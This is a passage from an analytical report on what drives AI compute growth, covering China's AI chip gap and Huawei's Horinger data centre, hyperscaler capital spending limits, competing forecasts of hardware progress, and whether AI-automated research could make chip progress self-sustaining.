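Huawei appears to have designed its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, to work around this problem. The previous chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's illustration, the smaller size would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. But the new chip has less room for circuits. It has about half the performance of an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI rates the 910C at about three-quarters of an H100 on 16-bit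 arithmetic.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. China's largest memory maker has only begun to mass-produce it, and the United States has restricted foreign supplies since the end of 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

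### Inside Huawei's data centre

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. They conclude that the site, in Inner Mongolia, runs about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

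Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another in the same region at 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is still less than an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has cost $6.4 billion so far, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's cost estimates for both Chinese sites work out to the same $38 million per megawatt, so they aren't independent evidence of what Huawei spent. The construction timeline is better evidence that Huawei could pay for a large site and finish it quickly, since builders started clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025.

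Horinger is also weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability than its size suggests, because it mostly reflects what Huawei could obtain from abroad. Many of the processor dice in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, which sold Huawei about $500 million of wafers through a shell company, and the memory came from South Korea. A later building, due to open in early 2028, will use the 950, which depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects that building to hold about 76,000 chips but add only 37,000 H100-equivalents.

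Chinese chips have willing buyers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan by the AI developer DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 of the high-bandwidth version of Huawei's 950 chip. That would be half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make of this version in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that if China could buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If that is right, access to chips limits China far more than money does.

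Huawei's own account is more optimistic. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought forward one version of its next chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its large multi-chip systems. The earlier release would narrow a three-to-four-year gap in chip performance by less than a year, and only if Huawei can make the chip in quantity.

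### Missing tools or a late start

China would be behind in chipmaking even with unrestricted access to every machine, because SMIC opened in 2000, thirteen years after TSMC. Comparing when the two companies reached similar processes is one way to separate the effect of the late start from that of the missing tools.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
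| 7 nanometres, without EUV | 2018 | 2022–2023 | 4 to 5 years |
| About 113 million transistors per square millimetre | 2019, with EUV | 2025, without EUV | about 6 years |

The lack of EUV cannot explain the lag in the first two rows, because TSMC did not use EUV for those processes either. A late start therefore seems to account for about four years. The extra two years in the last row are a rough measure of the delay the controls have caused so far, including the effect of restrictions on other equipment.

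A chipmaker shut out of the best technique now falls less far behind than it once would have, because the technique itself improves more slowly. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. TSMC reached 5 nanometres in 2020, so SMIC would by then be at least ten years behind. Epoch AI still expects TSMC's lead in density to stay at about a factor of two, whereas a ten-year lag would have meant a factor of 32 when density doubled every two years.

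The effect of a late start is clearer in software, because writing it doesn't require lithography machines. Huawei released its software for programming AI chips in 2018, eleven years after Nvidia released its own. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Heavy use by Chinese developers could eventually close this gap.

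Chinese companies have made more progress where they can buy the tools. They have decades of experience packaging chips, and export controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding one die on top of another. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits to make up for its larger transistors, starting with a phone chip in 2026. It reports that this chip has 54% more transistors in the same area. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they produce more heat and have lower yields, and Huawei does not expect to sell a stacked one until 2030.

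### Are technique and money complements?

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. The table sets out the cases to help judge whether money and technique are complements.

| Case | Money | Technique | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson computer, 1964–1983 | About $20 million a year at its peak | Fast switches, with unsolved faults and poor memory | IBM cancelled it |
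| Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, from 2005 | A few million dollars a year from each type of funder | None at the start | No successor by 2017 |
| Intel's 10-nanometre process, 2016–2019 | Over $12 billion a year for all research | Available, but Intel chose a harder version | Three years late |
| GlobalFoundries, 2018 | Sales of about $6 billion | Probably workable | It stopped at 12 nanometres |
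| EUV, 1986–2019 | More than €6 billion from ASML, plus other funders | Optics shown early, light source too weak | Volume production |
| China, from 2014 | Nearly $100 billion in national funds | Older machines only | Half of TSMC's density |

These cases fit reasonably well with the idea that money and technique are complements. The clearest success had both a sound method and a great deal of money, and the projects without a working method produced nothing that could replace silicon. But money can partly make up for a missing technique. SMIC and Intel used extra exposures in place of EUV and got denser chips, though late and with many defects. Money also helped create a technique when customers paid to finish developing EUV.

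The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because the failures received far less money than the success. EUV cost at least twenty times as much as IBM's Josephson programme, so superconducting computers may have needed billions that they never got. But funders also add money as a method shows promise, and IBM stopped because its own tests were going badly. Both explanations could be true, and six cases are too few to show how much each matters.

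Hindsight also makes it easier to judge whether a technique was workable. In 2012, EUV was eight years past its first target date and its light source was still 25 times too weak. Anyone drawing up this table then could reasonably have listed EUV next to the Josephson computer as an example of money spent without a workable method.

The choice of cases adds a further bias. Historians can study IBM's programme because it was large, famous and left an archive. Mody mentions Josephson projects at AT&T and Sperry, each about a tenth the size of IBM's, but far less is known about them. Companies have little reason to publicize their failures, so the number of funded projects that led nowhere is probably much higher than the number on record. Good ideas that were never funded are even harder to count. GlobalFoundries' 7-nanometre process appears in the table only because other companies funded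 similar ones and showed that they worked.

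## What the accounts predict for AI compute if spending stops rising

AI developers now have both working methods and a lot of money, so the recent growth in AI compute fits all four accounts of what drives computing performance. The accounts differ on what will happen when spending levels off.

### Where the present growth comes from

A developer can put more compute into a model by using faster chips, using more of them, or training for longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for the largest models released since 2018. The last column below shows each one's share of the total growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

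| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

Multiplied together, these trends give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers often disclose only some of the figures, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

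Faster chips therefore supplied about a quarter of the growth, and developers also paid more for those chips. Epoch AI's dashboard of trends, updated in November 2026, provides a more direct way to separate growth in spending from growth in compute per dollar. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that compute per dollar has improved about 1.4-fold a year and that spending accounts for 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The recent trend is uncertain because developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025.

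The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by lasting longer or using a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits.

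Epoch AI's table of quarterly chip sales can be used to separate industry-wide spending from performance per dollar. The total compute sold in a quarter is the spending on each chip multiplied by its performance per dollar, summed over all chips. Quarterly spending rose from $15.5 billion in the last quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold | Share due to spending |
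|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 43% |
| Both years | 3.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 10.1-fold | 59% |

Spending accounted for most of the growth in 2024. In 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, most of it came from more compute per dollar. The split depends heavily on the dates used. Measuring from the first quarter of 2023, when AI chip sales were only $3.8 billion, raises spending's share of the growth to 75%.

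This split does not identify causes. It attributes the 2.6-fold gain in performance per dollar to better chips, but Nvidia and its suppliers paid for the research behind those chips out of earlier sales. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, part of that gain might not have happened.

### An earlier forecast that money would run out

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long this growth could remain affordable. The cost of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so if the trend continued, the largest experiment would become ten times as expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

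Carey started from a rough estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that was then the largest experiment, cost about $10 million. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. If specialized hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years.

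The pace slowed before anyone reached those limits. Epoch AI's direct estimate of growth since 2018 is 4.2-fold a year, well under half the earlier factor. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, whereas seven years at the old pace would have multiplied compute about 17 million-fold. OpenAI spent a total of about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, still below Carey's limit for a single experiment. Carey had allowed for an earlier slowdown by presenting his dates as upper bounds.

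Carey's estimate of what companies could spend was much too low for the industry as a whole. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is larger than the sum he thought the US government could devote to one experiment. The comparison is loose, because Amazon's money pays for data centres that serve many customers for years. But Carey based his estimate on existing research budgets, and investors have since provided far more because AI products found paying customers. Such arithmetic can show that a growth rate is unsustainable, but it is a poor way to predict when that growth will end, because the limit on spending also changes.

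### How much further spending can rise

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Google for about $200 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for about $140 billion. The total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Most of it is for AI, but it also covers warehouses and other things.

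These companies no longer generate enough cash to pay for the expansion. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, compared capital spending by the four and Oracle with the cash their businesses generated. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, the first time spending had exceeded cash generated in records going back to 2011.

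Capital spending had doubled in a year, while operating cash had grown by 29%. If the companies could increase spending only as fast as operating cash, and cash kept growing at 29% a year, new computing capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.29 × 1.49) instead of 2.5-fold. A limit on borrowing would therefore slow the growth of AI compute well before spending stopped rising.

For now, investors are still lending to the five companies, which issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article gives a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash would cover.

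PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. However, when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to reduce their AI budgets.

Spending is unlikely to collapse suddenly, because the companies have already committed to future spending. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the future commitments of the same five at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years, though not all of it is for data centres. A plateau within a few years is easier to imagine. Oracle already expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026),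 from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

AI developers' customers ultimately have to cover these costs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. This growth lets both companies take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

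After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did the same. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. It would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion by 2029, or roughly 4% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

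### Power, memory and time to build

Companies cannot always buy capacity on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because some outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late, not because it wanted less. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) also reports that Meta linked an earlier increase in its spending forecast to higher prices for components such as chips and memory. Part of the growth in budgets therefore reflects higher prices and adds no computing power.

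Larger projects also run into slower suppliers. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
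| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait for investors who want to see returns before committing more money. Epoch AI calculates that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030, the date the trend implied, to about 2035. OpenAI has not slowed down yet. Its spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made this estimate, and it planned a threefold rise for 2026.

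Electricity is one reason large sites take years to build. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects at least 10 in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so electricity is more likely to delay growth than to stop it.

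Memory and packaging are currently scarcer than processor wafers. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that AI chips used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2025. Chipmakers could therefore divert wafers from phones and PCs as fast as their suppliers could provide memory and packaging. Another commenter expected this spare fab capacity to run short around 2028. After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as companies built new fabs, and building one takes four to five years.

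### The longest useful training run

Longer training has supplied a third of the growth in training compute, and it will stop helping soon. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date and can't change the chips or the algorithm after training starts. Starting earlier gives more training time, but it also means using worse chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run that lasts *T* years achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

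*T* × e^(−*gT*),

which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. So *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training times stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that would cost more.

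Slower hardware progress would raise the limit a little. If chips stopped improving, *g* would be ln 3 and the longest useful run would last about 11 months. This one-time gain of about a quarter would be less than one year of growth at the present rate.

### Nesov and Todd on what remains

Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, compared the systems that developers used to train their largest models. The system used for GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 chips and a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nesov expected OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, an increase of about 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a training system was meanwhile rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026.

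At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but the 2030 figure plausible only if AI has become much more capable by then. Once funding stops rising, he expects growth in training compute to fall to the rate at which compute gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

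Construction has roughly kept to his schedule so far. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than the 1.1 million he expected at Abilene. But his schedule requires about 15 million in 2028, and the largest site that Epoch AI projects, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million that January. To keep up, developers would have to train across several sites or announce much larger ones very soon.

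One commenter thinks Nesov exaggerates the slowdown because chipmakers would compete harder if demand levelled off, which would shrink Nvidia's profit margin and let the same money buy more chips. Nesov replied that removing the margin entirely would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. That saving equals 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, out of the roughly 22 years he expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take.

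Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, thinks Nesov may be too optimistic. He argues that better chips have depended on exponentially rising research budgets, which chip companies fund from sales. If total spending on chips levels off, so will research spending, and he suggests that gains in hardware efficiency would then "drop to near zero" rather than continue at 1.4-fold a year.

Nesov accepts that the trend could stop, which would make the slowdown worse. He uses 1.4 as a starting point because performance per dollar has kept rising through many changes of method that nobody could have specified in advance. This is close to the view that time alone predicts progress. Todd instead attributes progress almost entirely to investment, though he adds that sales of phones and other products might fund enough transistor research to keep progress going even if AI spending stalled.

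Observers would need several years to tell which account was right. The table shows the yearly growth of the world's total stock of AI compute, assuming that the compute sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, that spending then stays flat, and that nobody retires old chips.

| Year after spending levels off | Chips still improve 1.4-fold a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84-fold | 1.60-fold |
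| 2 | 1.64-fold | 1.38-fold |
| 3 | 1.55-fold | 1.27-fold |
| 5 | 1.46-fold | 1.18-fold |
| Total after five years | 10-fold | 4-fold |

The stock of AI compute keeps growing even if chips stop improving, because buyers add new chips to those they already have. Five more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would have multiplied the stock by nearly 100, so most of the slowdown comes from spending no longer rising. Nesov and Todd agree on that part.

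### What flat research effort would do to progress

Bloom and colleagues' formula for chips, in which each doubling requires more research than the last, gives a way to test Todd's claim. Take λ = 1, so that growth is proportional to research effort, and β = 0.19, the rate at which further progress gets harder. Transistor counts start out growing at 35% a year with continuous compounding. If effort then stays constant, the growth rate after *t* years is

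0.35 / (1 + 0.19 × 0.35 × *t*),

and the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a factor of (1 + 0.19 × 0.35 × *t*)^(1/0.19).

| Years | Growth rate under flat effort | Total growth, flat effort | Total growth, effort still rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | – | – |
| 5 | 26% | 4.5-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 21% | 15-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 15% | 86-fold | about 1,100-fold |

On these numbers, progress would slow, as Todd says, but it wouldn't come close to stopping. The difference would be hard to notice for the first five years. After twenty years, transistor counts would still be doubling about every four and a half years, but chips would have only a thirteenth as many transistors as they would have had with rising effort. If the industry halved its research effort and kept it there, the growth rate would halve at once, and transistor counts would grow only 15-fold in twenty years.

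The growth rate declines slowly because the chip industry's research effort had been growing by only 6.8% a year, which matches the product 0.19 × 0.35 in the formula. Once effort stops rising, the time the growth rate takes to halve is one divided by the earlier growth rate of effort, or about 15 years for transistors.

An industry that had relied on faster growth in research would slow down sooner. Suppose research on AI chips has been growing at 30% a year, and this growth is needed to improve performance per dollar by 49% a year. If research then stayed flat, progress would slow to half its initial rate in a little over three years. Over twenty years, performance per dollar would improve about 13-fold instead of nearly 3,000-fold, and by the end it would be growing at less than 6% a year. That is much closer to what Todd expects.

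Bloom and colleagues' data stop in 2014, before AI chips were a large business, so they don't show which case fits AI chips better. These chips depend both on transistors, which the whole industry has spent decades improving through research effort that grew slowly, and on design work and software, which have expanded quickly with AI sales.

There are other reasons why the result for transistor counts may not carry over to price-performance. Some make the calculation too optimistic:

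- **Cost was harder to improve than density.** By Mack's figures, each halving of a transistor's cost required about twice as much additional research as each doubling of density. A higher β makes progress slow down faster.
- **Density no longer grows at 35% a year.** At 20%, roughly the recent pace, twenty years of flat effort would bring a 20-fold gain rather than 86-fold.
- **Flat spending means falling effort.** If researchers' pay rises 3% a year faster than prices, a constant budget will pay for half as many of them after 23 years.
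- **The formula has no smallest transistor.** It cannot represent a method that runs out.

Other factors make this prediction too pessimistic. Chip companies could spend a larger share of their revenue on research, and research done while budgets were rising would keep producing better chips for some time after budgets levelled off. A fall in Nvidia's margin would also raise performance per dollar, though only once. Performance per dollar also doesn't measure everything that buyers gain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

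These points suggest that hardware progress would probably slow to less than 1.4-fold a year some years after spending levelled off, but would not stop. Nesov's figure is a reasonable guide to the first few years but probably too high for the following twenty.

### Predictions under rising, flat and falling spending

Wright's law makes predictions much like those of the investment account. Flat spending does not mean flat output, because each dollar buys more transistors as they get cheaper. With Lafond and colleagues' estimates, an experience exponent of 0.85 and cumulative production growing at 58% a year, transistors per dollar start out growing at about 50% a year. If spending then stays constant, the rate after *t* years is

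0.85 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.15 × 0.58 × *t*),

which comes to about 18% after twenty years. Halving the spending would halve the rate at once, just as halving research effort does.

A plateau in total spending would therefore do little to distinguish the experience account from the investment account. It would be more informative if chip companies cut research but kept production high, or cut production but maintained research. A plateau could distinguish both accounts from the time account, and from the technique account if today's methods still had room to improve.

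The table gives each account's prediction for the performance per dollar of AI chips. In the last column, spending halves and stays at that level. Total compute would also rise or fall with spending.

| Account | Spending keeps rising | Spending stays flat | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Gains slow as today's methods run out, however much buyers spend | The same slowdown at about the same time | The same slowdown, as long as companies still pay to apply known methods |
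| Investment | Steady gains while research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty | Gains shrink year by year, halving in about 15 years if AI chips behave like transistor counts and in about three if research had been growing at 30% a year | The growth rate halves at once, then keeps falling |
| Production experience | Steady gains while cumulative production grows exponentially | Gains shrink year by year, from about 50% to 18% after twenty years for transistors | The growth rate halves at once, even if research budgets stay the same |
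| Time | About 49% a year | About 49% a year | About 49% a year |

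## Whether AI could do the research, and where physics sets a limit

If researchers' wages keep rising, a flat research budget pays for fewer of them each year. It could pay for more research if AI systems learn to do the work, because running them gets cheaper as chips improve. If sustained investment drives progress, progress could continue, or even speed up, after spending levels off. If progress depends on specific techniques, more researchers, human or AI, only use up the remaining improvements sooner, so the long-run forecast depends on how much improvement is still possible.

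### What ten times the research effort would buy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation in which progress in chips depends on both research spending and a physical ceiling. Its hardware equation has the same form as Bloom and colleagues' formula, with one more factor at the end:

growth rate of *H* = θ × *I*^λ × *H*^(−φ) × (ln *H*max − ln *H*) / (ln *H*max − ln *H*₀)

- *H* is hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that one dollar of hardware can perform. *H*₀ is its starting value and *H*max its ceiling.
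- *I* is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ converts it into growth.
- λ measures how much extra spending helps, and φ how much harder progress becomes as chips improve.

The last factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. The scale is logarithmic, so the factor is one half when chips have completed half the doublings between those two points.

By default, *H* starts at 10¹⁸ and can rise 100,000-fold. Research spending starts at $100 billion a year, and efficiency grows at 27.5% a year with continuous compounding. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.077. Ten times the spending therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, to 38% a year.

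The table projects the equation forward from those values. The last column assumes that the extra research takes two years to affect the chips buyers can get. Epoch AI cites a range of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a fab's construction to the start of production.

| Years | Research stays at $100 billion | Ten times as much, no delay | Ten times as much, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4-fold | 5.2-fold | 4.4-fold |
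| 10 | 9.5-fold | 19-fold | 16-fold |
| 20 | 47-fold | 119-fold | 110-fold |

The delay removes nearly half of the extra gain over the first five years, but by year 20 it leaves chips only about 8% behind. *GATE* instead accounts for construction by assuming that new computing capacity gets more expensive the faster companies try to add it.

A tenfold budget achieves so little because λ is low, and the evidence for that low value is weak. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of human effort on Stockfish, a chess program, because that case had the best data. It then multiplied by 0.35, assuming that research labour rises less than in proportion to spending. But AI systems might supply the labour directly, and 0.4 would then be more suitable. With λ at 0.4, the other values unchanged and no delay, a tenfold increase would improve chips 90-fold in ten years rather than 19-fold.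 With λ at 1, the value Bloom and colleagues usually assume, the gain would be about 8,000-fold.

Data on chips cannot show which value is right for so large a jump, because research effort in the industry took about ten years to double. A formula that fits such slow growth may fail badly when effort rises tenfold at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for AI research in general. Forecasters usually infer the returns to research from historical growth, but even a large number of researchers cannot work at the same time on steps that depend on each other's results.

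### When better chips pay for their own research

Research by AI differs from a one-time budget increase because it gets cheaper each time chips improve. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor density requires about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research, and a fixed budget buys twice as much AI work each time chips double in performance per dollar. Total research effort then rises by a factor of 2^*s* with each doubling. If *s* is 0.19, the increase is 14%, which is just enough to keep progress steady without more people or money. With a larger share, progress would accelerate.

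The required share is higher if cost is harder to improve than density. It is roughly 35% using Mack's cost figures and 55% (0.077 ÷ 0.14) using the default values in *GATE*. All these thresholds assume that more AI work remains useful no matter how much there is. If engineers have to wait for a machine or a test result, extra AI work adds little, and the relevant share falls.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study such loops across several research fields at once. Better chips let AI systems do more research on software, and better software makes each chip more useful for research on chips. Higher output also pays for more research. The strengths of these links form a matrix, a table of numbers in which each entry gives the effect of one field on another. In their model, growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue,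 a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1.

As a made-up example, suppose that a 1% improvement in either chips or software makes the next improvement in the same field 0.8% larger and the next improvement in the other field 0.3% larger. Alone, either field would slow down, because its improvements would grow by a smaller percentage than its level. If both improve by 1%, the next improvement in each is 1.1% larger, and the growth rate rises. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1.

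In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere would produce a singularity within six years. In mathematics, a singularity is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. No real quantity can do that, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the simulation stopped it. They also report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is hardest to meet in chipmaking, where much of the research takes place in a factory.

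### Design and manufacturing

Chip design already uses a lot of software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better chips running better design tools as an example of a feedback loop that existed before modern AI. AI that replaced engineers in a growing share of the work would be new, and each advance would then speed up more of the process.

The best-known results concern narrow tasks, and the companies that built the tools made most of the measurements:

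- **Arranging a chip's large blocks.** Google researchers reported in 2021 that machine learning could do this in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of engineers who needed months. Academic researchers who tested the method in 2023 found that older optimization techniques often did better. Google replied that they had not trained the system in advance as its own researchers had.
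- **Designing arithmetic circuits.** Nvidia reported in 2022 that an AI system had designed an adder 25% smaller than a commercial tool's version with the same delay. Its H100 chip contains thousands of circuits designed this way.
- **Simplifying existing designs.** Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had adopted the change for a coming AI chip.

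A 25% smaller adder does not make a whole chip 25% smaller, and a layout finished in six hours does not bring a chip to market months earlier if the other steps take as long as before. None of these results measures the effect on the 3,000 person-years that, by Dally's estimate, go into a new Nvidia GPU. They show that AI can do useful design work, but not that it has changed the rate of progress in performance per dollar.

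Process development, working out how to manufacture smaller or better transistors, is harder to speed up. Engineers can use AI to choose experiments and interpret measurements, but they still have to wait months for test wafers, as Intel's engineers did at 10 nanometres. New machines take years to develop and build. Suppose a generation of chips takes one year to design and another to manufacture and test. Making design ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 months to about 13, and no further speedup in design could bring it below 12.

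AI could still contribute a lot through design, which produced most of Nvidia's thousandfold gain in speed. But the methods behind that gain can yield little further improvement, so AI would need to find new ones.

Improvements in chips also spread slowly, because a better chip helps only those who buy it, while better software can raise the output of every chip already installed. *GATE* assumes that the computing stock loses about 30% of its capacity each year through wear and obsolescence. At that rate, half of today's chips would still be in use a little over two years from now.

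### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether AI research has become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They considered only software and left research on chips for later work.

Their test follows one trip around the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their estimates:

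1. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient (one natural-log unit) raises the index by about 6.5 points.
2. Each point adds some fraction, *x*, to research effort.
3. Algorithms improve about as fast as research effort grows, since both have been tripling each year. The return to effort is therefore about 1.

The loop sustains itself if 6.5 × *x* × 1 is greater than 1, so *x* must be at least 0.15, or 15% more research effort for each point.

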